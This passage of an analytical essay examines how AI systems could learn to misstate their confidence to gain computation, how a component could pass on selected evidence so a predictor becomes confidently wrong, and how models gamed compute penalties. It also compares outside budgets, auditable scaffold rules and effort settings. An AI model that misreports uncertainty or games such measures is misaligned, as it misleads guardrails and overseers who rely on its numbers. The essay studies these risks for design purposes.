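When a system is asked whether an action is safe, a penalty for stated uncertainty leads it to report a 10% risk as zero, and a guardrail that uses this number will miss the risk. A reward for stated uncertainty leads it to report the same risk as 20%, which may block useful actions but is less dangerous.

Someone who knows *V* can partly undo the distortion. When stating more uncertainty brings more computation, a report of 0.80 means a belief of 0.90. But a report of 0.50 could come from any belief between 0.40 and 0.60, and when stated uncertainty is penalized, a report of 1.00 could come from any belief of 0.90 or more.

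Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive a general version of the formula. For a small stake, the report moves away from the belief by the slope of *V* divided by the curvature of the score, which measures how sharply the expected score falls as the two separate. The curvature of the Brier score is 2 everywhere. The logarithmic score curves much more sharply near certainty, so the same slope on its scale would lower the report for a belief of 0.90 only to about 0.88. A different score can therefore shrink the distortion, but no smooth proper score removes it.

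They also show that a decision maker can compensate for the distortion by raising the threshold for approval. Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to act and reports the probability that the action will succeed. People should approve if that probability is at least 0.4. Permission is worth 0.09 to the agent on the Brier scale, so it is worthwhile for the agent to overstate the probability by up to 0.3 (0.3² = 0.09). If people approve every report of at least 0.4, agents with beliefs as low as 0.1 will get permission. If people require a report of at least 0.7 instead, only agents with beliefs of at least 0.4 will find it worthwhile to report that much.

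People then always make the right decision, but every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. Engineers could ration computation in a similar way, as long as nobody used the reports for anything else.

### When the incentive disappears

In these examples, the value of the budget depends only on the report. In practice, extra computation is worth more to a system that is really unsure. Let *n*(*r*) be the number of checks that a report of *r* brings, and let *G*(*n*, *p*) be the expected reduction in the final loss from running *n* checks with a belief of *p*. If training counts only the final loss and a penalty *c* for each check, an interim report affects the total only through

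*G*(*n*(*r*), *p*) − *c* *n*(*r*).

If the rule *n*(*r*) assigns each reported belief the number of checks that is best for it, an honest report gets the system the best number for its actual belief, so no other report can do better. The system has no reason to exaggerate its doubt, because the extra checks wouldn't be worth their penalty.

In the worked query, a system with a lead of two has a belief of 0.941 and should stop. It could get another check by reporting 0.8, which would reduce its expected loss by 0.0061 but carry a penalty of 0.05. The false report is worthwhile only if the penalty falls on someone else, for example when queries share a server and none is penalized for using it.

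A bad allocation rule can make a false report useful even when the system bears the full penalty. The one-step rule stops the worked query too early, at a belief of 0.8. The system could reduce its expected total by 0.0076 if it understated its confidence until the lead reached two. This would mislead a guardrail or a person who also used the interim number as a probability, but it would do no harm if the number only controlled the checks.

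The incentive to misreport uncertainty disappears when a single objective covers both final accuracy and the amount of computation actually used, and nobody else uses the estimate that controls the budget. PonderNet's halting unit meets both conditions, because training adjusts it to reduce the total loss and its output only determines when to stop.

In the Scientist AI design, the guardrail uses the Predictor's released probabilities to judge risk, so the Predictor would violate the second condition if those probabilities also set its budget. Engineers could avoid this by training a separate estimate of the value of computation and never releasing it. The budget would then not depend on the released probability, so *V* would be flat.

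### Forecasts about computations that never run

A separate estimate can be hard to check. To choose among computations, a controller may have to forecast how much each would help, but engineers can check only the forecasts for computations that the system runs. Economists have studied the same problem with human experts.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a firm choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The firm will invest in whichever looks more likely to be profitable and pay the expert according to how much the expert improved the forecast for that investment.

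If the expert is honest, the firm chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the existing forecast for wind was already right. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the firm chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues credit the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm with the underlying 2010 result. If the forecast determines the decision maker's choice with no randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try.

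The firm can restore honesty by choosing at random, as long as it gives every option some chance and divides the expert's score by the chance of the option it picked. For example, it could follow the forecast 95% of the time and choose the other option 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 20 when it does. On average, the expert then earns as much as if the firm had tried both. Lying about wind now loses the expert 0.32 on the wind forecast, which turns the expected gain of 2/9 into a loss of about 0.10. Chen and colleagues compare the firm to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

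A random computation wastes only a little time, unlike a random investment, which could ruin a firm. A controller that chooses between two or three computations could therefore use this method easily, but it works badly for the Explainer. If one choice in 20 were random and spread evenly over a thousand candidate statements, each candidate would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of being picked at random. Its score would then need a weight of 20,000, so a few rare results would dominate training.

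Random choice also doesn't remove the incentive described at the start of this section. Chen and colleagues assume that the expert doesn't care which option the firm picks, but a system that gains from extra computation has a stake in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts who have such a stake for whatever they lose when the decision goes against their interests. For a computation budget, this would mean subtracting *V*(*r*) from the reward, so engineers would need to know how much the budget is worth to the system.

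In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision maker always follows the recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same failure. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast earns an expected 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert scores higher by recommending the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict.

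Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule that rewards good recommendations can strictly reward an expert's honesty only about the outcome's expected utility. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. A metareasoning controller rewarded for predicting the results of its own computations would favour useless computations, because "no change" is easy to predict. The equivalent of giving the controller a share is rewarding it for final accuracy minus a penalty for computation, which is already the reward in a metalevel decision process.

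Another remedy is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores each predictor relative to the others, so that the scores add up to zero. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easily predicted outcome, because that helps its rivals just as much. With suitable decision rules, the decision maker can still choose the best action every time, although one of these rules picks a random action if the predictors make even slight errors. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomization, compensation and competition as interchangeable ways to stop advice from affecting the evidence used to score it.

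### Lower uncertainty and lower error

The 2025 version of Scientist AI would reward its reasoning stage for finding short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest the same objective for a short-term guardrail built from an existing language model. Their method, called a GFlowNet, trains a network to sample candidates in proportion to their reward, so it would produce a variety of good explanations instead of only the best one.

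This objective works if uncertainty falls only when error falls. When Skyrms's condition M holds, the two fall together on average. The expected drop in *b*(1 − *b*), the system's own estimate of its Brier loss, equals the expected drop in the actual loss. But the condition requires the system to take into account how it obtained its evidence.

Suppose an Explainer could run the checks from the worked query and pass on only some of the results, while the Predictor treated those results as complete. The system starts at 0.5, and each check is right 80% of the time.

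| Results passed on | Stated uncertainty, *b*(1 − *b*) | Actual expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| All of three checks | 0.085 on average | 0.085 |
| Two of three checks that agree | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| The first two that come out "yes", however many checks this takes | 0.055 | 0.445 |

Among any three yes-or-no checks, at least two must agree, so an Explainer can always find a matching pair to pass on. The Predictor then becomes 94.1% confident, but its answer is right only 89.6% of the time. If the Explainer passes on only "yes" results, the system is equally confident in "yes" even when the true answer is no, and its expected loss is much higher than if it had run no checks.

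An objective that rewards short explanations and low uncertainty would score both kinds of selection higher than the full record. The length penalty doesn't prevent this, because each selective explanation contains only two statements. Finding two "yes" results takes 6.25 checks on average, but the discarded results don't appear in the explanation.

Engineers can avoid the problem in training by rewarding lower error on records with known answers. For example, De Sabbata and colleagues reward a chain of thought based on how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, so an explanation that makes the model confidently wrong lowers the reward. For a new query without a known answer, the system can measure only its own uncertainty, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about which explanations help.

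As a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues would require explanations to have "internal coherence", measured by the joint probability of their statements. In the lawn example, treating "the sprinkler was off" as a fact raises the probability of rain from 0.46 to 0.82. This reduces the stated uncertainty from 0.248 to 0.149 but raises the actual expected loss to 0.378. The statement has only a 38% chance of being true, which counts against the explanation. Adding three independent details, each with a 10% chance of being true, would lower the explanation's joint probability to about 1 in 2,600.

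A coherence score therefore discourages invented or contradictory statements, but it can't detect omissions. If an Explainer reported only the "yes" results, its statements would all be true and have a joint probability of 1. To catch the omission, engineers would have to score the procedure that selected the statements or show the Predictor the discarded results.

In the 2026 design, the system can't just assume that the sprinkler was off, because the Predictor estimates how likely that is and the answer averages over both cases. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must make some of the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, and that training penalizes this. The training objective is lowest when the Predictor outputs the posterior, so unwarranted certainty raises the objective.

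This protects a coherent Predictor well. If the Predictor is incoherent, the choice of statements still affects the answer, and an Explainer trained on the 2025 objective could learn to choose the statements that produce the most unwarranted confidence.

Bengio and colleagues also define a measure of overconfidence that could help reveal this. With its tolerance set at 0.2, the measure counts queries on which the Predictor gives an answer a probability above 0.9 when the posterior is below 0.8, and the equivalent cases near zero. They prove that the share of such queries approaches zero with more training if the Predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all queries. But the measure covers only confident mistakes. If the Predictor received more computation for reporting more uncertainty, and it reported 0.8 instead of 0.9, the measure wouldn't count the error.

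### Training a model to state its confidence

Language models can learn to report their confidence in words, and a scoring rule can be part of their reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train reasoning models to give an answer together with a confidence *q*. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (*q* − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))².

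A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with none. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The reward is therefore highest when *q* = *p*. It then equals *p*², which is higher for better answers, so the model doesn't have to choose between accuracy and honest confidence.

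Other combinations can fail. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state almost no confidence in it, and receive a reward close to 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The deliberate error would earn more on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The expert in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example fails in the same way, by preferring a predictable bad outcome.

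*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the Brier score's advantage to its being bounded, so no single report can incur an unlimited penalty. But the relative weight of the two terms also matters. If engineers doubled the weight on the Brier term, an honest answer would earn an expected *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5, and the model would again do better by deliberately answering its hardest questions incorrectly.

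Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward substantially improved it and kept accuracy high, on tasks like those in training and on new ones. Their models were also better calibrated than classifiers trained afterwards to estimate confidence. These results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to report its uncertainty more accurately, but they don't test what happens when the stated confidence also sets a budget, because confidence affects this reward only through the Brier term. If engineers added the *V*(*r*) from the start of this section, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 90% chance of being correct would move from 0.9 to 0.8.

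### Has a network learned to misreport?

There seems to be no published case of a network learning to misstate its uncertainty to change its computation budget. Most experiments on stopping by confidence couldn't have produced one. *Reasoning Theater* and Pagadala, who tested a rule based on changes in the prediction, both added the stopping rule after training, so the model couldn't adapt to it. Such a rule can still stop too early if the model is overconfident, but that is ordinary miscalibration.

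The decline in calibration under ordinary reinforcement learning is also weak evidence that models misreport their confidence strategically. Because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence and has no incentive to state it accurately.

Graves's halting networks came closer to misreporting when they learned to run many passes under a penalty that barely reflected them, so the number that determined the penalty no longer described how much the network computed. Models that received a bonus for skipping thought also exploited the way engineers measured computation, by reasoning inside their "immediate" answers. Neither case is a false report of a belief, but both make it plausible that training would teach a model to misstate its confidence if its computation budget depended on what it stated.

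Detecting such a distortion from outcomes would be slow. A report of 0.8 from a system that believes 0.9 looks the same as an honest report from a system that believes 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect a shift of size *d* grows as 1/*d*², so detecting a shift of 0.1 takes roughly a hundred outcomes, and detecting a shift of 0.01 takes roughly ten thousand.

The distribution of reports could reveal the distortion sooner. Under the budget rule from the start of this section, reports would cluster at exactly 0.5 if stating uncertainty brought more computation. If stating uncertainty were penalized, they would cluster at 0 and 1 and leave a gap between 0.4 and 0.6.

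An experiment could also distinguish strategic misreporting from ordinary miscalibration. Researchers could train several copies of a model on the same questions, giving some more computation when they report doubt, penalizing others for reporting it, and setting the budget for the rest independently of confidence. They would then give all the copies equal computation and compare their reports on new questions. If the copies were equally accurate but their reports shifted in opposite directions under the first two rules, the budget rule would be the cause. If all the copies were overconfident to the same degree, the cause would be ordinary miscalibration.

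## What is lost if the budget is fixed from outside?

If a system's stated confidence has no effect on its budget, the system can't gain computation by misstating its confidence. The simplest way to arrange this is to have someone outside the system set the budget. This also takes a choice away from the learned controller, but it wastes some computation. How much it wastes depends on who sets the budget and what they know about the query.

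| Arrangement | Who decides | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed budget for all queries | The engineer, once | The number |
| A budget set by the user | The user, for each query or session | The setting, and how much computation the system used |
| A written rule based on visible features | The engineer, by writing the rule | The features, the rule and the resulting budget for every query |
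| A learned controller | The network, as training shaped it | Its choices and their results, plus whatever probes find inside it |

### A mixture of clear and doubtful queries

Suppose half of all queries start from a probability of 0.5, as the worked query did, and the other half start at 64/65, or about 0.985, because the quick answer is already reliable. Each check is still right 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05.

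If every query has to get the same number of checks, the best number is zero, which gives an average loss of (0.25 + 0.0151)/2 = 0.1326. One check per query would reduce the total for a doubtful query from 0.25 to 0.21 but raise the total for a clear one from 0.015 to 0.065, because a check barely improves an answer that is almost certain. The average would rise to 0.1373.

A written rule can give one check to each query that starts at 0.5 and none to the rest. The optimal policy keeps checking the doubtful queries until one answer leads by two. The table also includes versions of that policy that cap the number of checks.

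| Budget for doubtful queries | Total for a doubtful query | Average over all queries | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.2500 | 0.1326 | 0% |
| One check | 0.2100 | 0.1126 | 84% |
| Until the lead is two, at most three checks | 0.2048 | 0.1100 | 95% |
| Until the lead is two, at most five checks | 0.2032 | 0.1092 | 98% |
| Until the lead is two, no ceiling | 0.2024 | 0.1088 | 100% |

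The one-check rule misses 16% of the gain because it fixes the number of checks in advance. An engineer could also write and audit a short rule like "stop at a lead of two", which gets the whole gain, so the loss doesn't come from having a person write the rule. A ceiling set from outside loses very little here, as long as the system can stop before reaching it.

The example favours the one-check rule in several ways. The starting probability is visible and accurate, and it is all anyone needs to work out how much a check would help. The engineer also knows how reliable the checks are. The mix of queries helps the rule too. If 80% of them were doubtful, the best uniform budget would be one check, and the rule would get only 62% of the gain over that budget. More of the gain would then come from reacting to the results of the checks.

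The rule fails if the visible features don't show whether computation would help. Suppose half of the doubtful queries are about how a fair coin landed, so a check leaves the probability at 0.5 and adds 0.05 to the loss. The average total for doubtful queries under the rule is then (0.21 + 0.30)/2 = 0.255, which is worse than running no checks. A controller that had learned to recognize coin questions and handled the others optimally would reach 0.226. An engineer could match it by adding an exception for coin questions to the rule, but only after noticing the problem.

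### Measured gains in language models

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared a written rule with a learned one. Their system samples between one and 16 answers to a question and takes a majority vote. To find the best number of samples for each training question, they collected 48 answers, estimated the accuracy at each budget, and subtracted a fixed penalty per sample. They then used supervised learning, without reinforcement learning, to train a small classifier to predict the best number from features such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and the model's uncertainty on one quick call.

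The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with about two samples per question on average.

| Model | Same budget for all | More samples for longer questions | Learned classifier | Best possible allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 52.0% |

The classifier got about 83% of the possible gain for both models, and the length rule got about 14%. The uniform budget is a weak baseline because it takes a majority vote between two answers, which either agree or tie, so the second sample adds nothing. In a separate test on pooled data, the classifier chose the best budget 82% of the time and ended up 1.9 points below the best possible accuracy.

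The length rule did much worse than the rule in the worked example because the length of a question is a poor guide to how much another sample would help. But the classifier also had an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which the length rule lacked, so the classifier's advantage could come from better information, learning, or both.

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) tested written rules that were given the model's true pass rate on every problem, meaning the chance that one attempt succeeds. The best published rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap, so harder problems get more attempts. The results below are for an average of 16 attempts per problem. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

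| Model and problems | Average pass rate | Best possible gain over a uniform budget | Share the rule gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The rule fails on hard problems because it spends attempts on hopeless ones. If a problem has a pass rate *p* and *k* attempts are already planned for it, one more raises the chance of solving it by

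*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a problem has a pass rate of 50%, the first attempt adds 0.5 to the chance of solving it, and the sixth still adds about 0.016. If the pass rate is 1%, even the first attempt adds only 0.01. So the easier problem should get six attempts before the harder one gets any. When the budget is tight, the best allocation gives most attempts to problems of medium difficulty. Bae surveyed 221 papers on allocating computation in language models and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts.

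The correct formula is also a written rule, and it requires only the pass rates. With pass rates estimated from a similar model's record on the same problems, it raised the Pythia models' scores on MATH by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but it gave Llama-3-70B about zero improvement on programming problems.

Bae found the same pattern when a program could check each answer and solved problems left the pool. Without information about individual problems, no method tested clearly beat trying each unsolved problem in turn. Given a related model's past results, a standard method raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% in the hardest case. That gain disappeared when the correlation between the past results and the true pass rates fell to 0.3–0.4. When strong language models judged difficulty from the text alone, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the weakest models' pass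 rates, and using them brought little or no gain.

A general predictor mostly answers new questions, for which no such record exists, and a program can check few of its answers. Bae makes no claim about new user queries. For such queries, as for halting networks, much of the useful information probably comes from how the answer changes during the computation, which a written rule can use as well as a learned controller can. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) supports this approach, reporting that allocating a fixed total by uncertainty beat a uniform budget on average across five models, mainly with only about four to eight samples per question.

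In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) built a rule that people can fully audit. It scores a prompt on features such as length, mathematical symbols and the model's confidence, then converts the scores into a budget of one to eight samples. For any prompt, it can show which features were high and how each changed the budget. Kashaniyan and Jannesari accept that a learned policy would probably fit the training data more closely.

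On MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rule used 14.5% fewer samples than a fixed budget of eight, but accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. On GSM8K it used 3.9% fewer, with almost no change in accuracy. The experiments didn't include a fixed budget of seven samples, which would have used 12.5% fewer on both benchmarks.

The rule gave more samples to GSM8K than to MATH, although MATH is harder. This is probably because the score rises with the number of words and sentences, and school arithmetic problems are often written as stories. Anyone who reads the rule can find and correct this kind of mistake, which would be harder to trace in a neural network. The rule also uses a record of past performance on similar prompts, so one query can affect the budget of the next even when the rule is readable.

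### Effort settings in current models

An outside limit can also act directly on a chain of thought. Budget forcing, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops a model's reasoning at a set length, or prolongs it by preventing it from ending and adding the word "Wait". It does this whether or not more reasoning would help, and Ghosal and colleagues found that forced continuation can lower accuracy.

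AI companies have largely replaced exact reasoning budgets with looser settings. With earlier Claude models, developers could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, though the model might not use them all. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the Claude 5 models reject requests that set such a budget. Developers instead choose one of five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

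Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, within an effort level, the model decides on each request whether to think and how much. At low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max effort it always thinks. Developers using OpenAI's reasoning models also specify an effort level, and OpenAI lists the same five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default.

An effort level works much like the penalty per computation in a metalevel decision process, although the companies' documentation doesn't describe it in those terms. In the mixture of queries above, a penalty of 0.07 would justify one check on each doubtful query, a penalty of 0.05 would justify checking until the lead is two, and a penalty of 0.01 would justify checking until it is three. The clear queries would get no checks at any of these penalties. The user sets the penalty, and the controller allocates computation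 among the queries.

Developers can also set strict limits. A cap on output tokens cuts off any response that reaches it. For long-running agents, *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that the platform enforces by tracking usage and pausing the session, so the cap doesn't depend on the model limiting its own use.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer limit for some models. The model receives a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace its work, but may exceed the budget to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may narrow the task, stop early or decline to start. So an outside limit can affect what the system attempts as well as how long it computes.

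Developers know the effort level and the number of tokens billed, so they can measure how much the model reasons on different kinds of request. But Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. It returns a summary written by a different model, or no text at all, so developers have little direct evidence of why one query received ten times as much reasoning as another.

### What the network can still choose

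A network can use a fixed budget in different ways. In the exams with a shared token budget, Fan and colleagues fixed the total and let the model divide it among the problems. On exams with 20 problems, the open models did no identifiable reasoning on 51% of the problems on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did none on 69%. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) tries to improve such choices by training a model first to assess individual problems and then to divide a strict token budget among them. The network still doesn't control the total, but training shapes the division much more strongly.

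A fixed budget for each step can also lead a system to take more steps, as when the Sokoban network walked in circles. Preventing this requires a limit on the whole query, including tool calls and any programs the system starts.

The strongest argument for an outside limit is that it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. If a query can run at most 64 passes, and the network can't change that number or start another query, then nothing it has learned can make it run 65. A limit on a learned controller's average use wouldn't guarantee this.

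Competition gives developers a reason not to fix the budget from outside. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that a medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial, and the same applies to computation. In the mixture of queries above, the best uniform budget has a 22% higher average loss than the optimal policy, so a developer who used it would be at a clear disadvantage. The one-check rule's loss is only 3.5% higher than the optimal policy's, which a developer might accept to get a rule that people can audit.

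One of Gwern's examples suggests that simple rules often get most of the benefit. The longest delays are much shorter when each customer looks at two queues and joins the better one than when customers choose a queue at random. Looking at three or more adds comparatively little. The pressure to use a learned controller is greater when the only available rule is poor, such as allocating computation by the length of the question. The move from exact reasoning budgets to effort levels is consistent with this.

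### Putting the choice in scaffold code

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues don't say which component should choose between a direct answer and a slower one that averages over the Explainer's statements. The scaffold is a natural place for that choice, because people can audit its criteria. A simple version could work like this:

1. Ask the Predictor for a direct answer, and stop if the probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95.
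2. Otherwise, draw four sets of statements from the Explainer and average the resulting answers.
3. Keep drawing until a new set of four changes the average by less than 0.01, or until the total reaches 64.

An auditor could read every threshold and see from a log why each query stopped. The rule adapts to each query, like the policy of stopping at a lead of two, but nothing in it comes from training. If engineers added it only after training, the Predictor also could not have learned to adjust its reports to the rule.

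The rule would miss direct answers that are confident and wrong, because it never checks them. Engineers could have the scaffold send a random 1% of the queries with confident direct answers through the full procedure. If the slower answers often differed from the direct ones, the engineers would know that the thresholds were too loose. This test compares the system's answers with each other, not with later events, so choosing thresholds this way wouldn't favour answers that influence the world.

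A more efficient scaffold could use the Predictor to estimate how far another set of statements would probably move the answer, and continue while the expected squared change was above a fixed threshold. This is explicit metareasoning in which ordinary code uses the network's forecast to decide whether to continue. A scaffold that compared several possible computations in this way would be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but people could read its objective. They still couldn't see how the network made its forecasts, and forecasts about computations that never ran would be hard to check.

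The code also can't choose the statements itself, because there are far too many possible sets to compare. The scaffold could limit how many sets the system draws and record each one, while a trained network still chose their contents.
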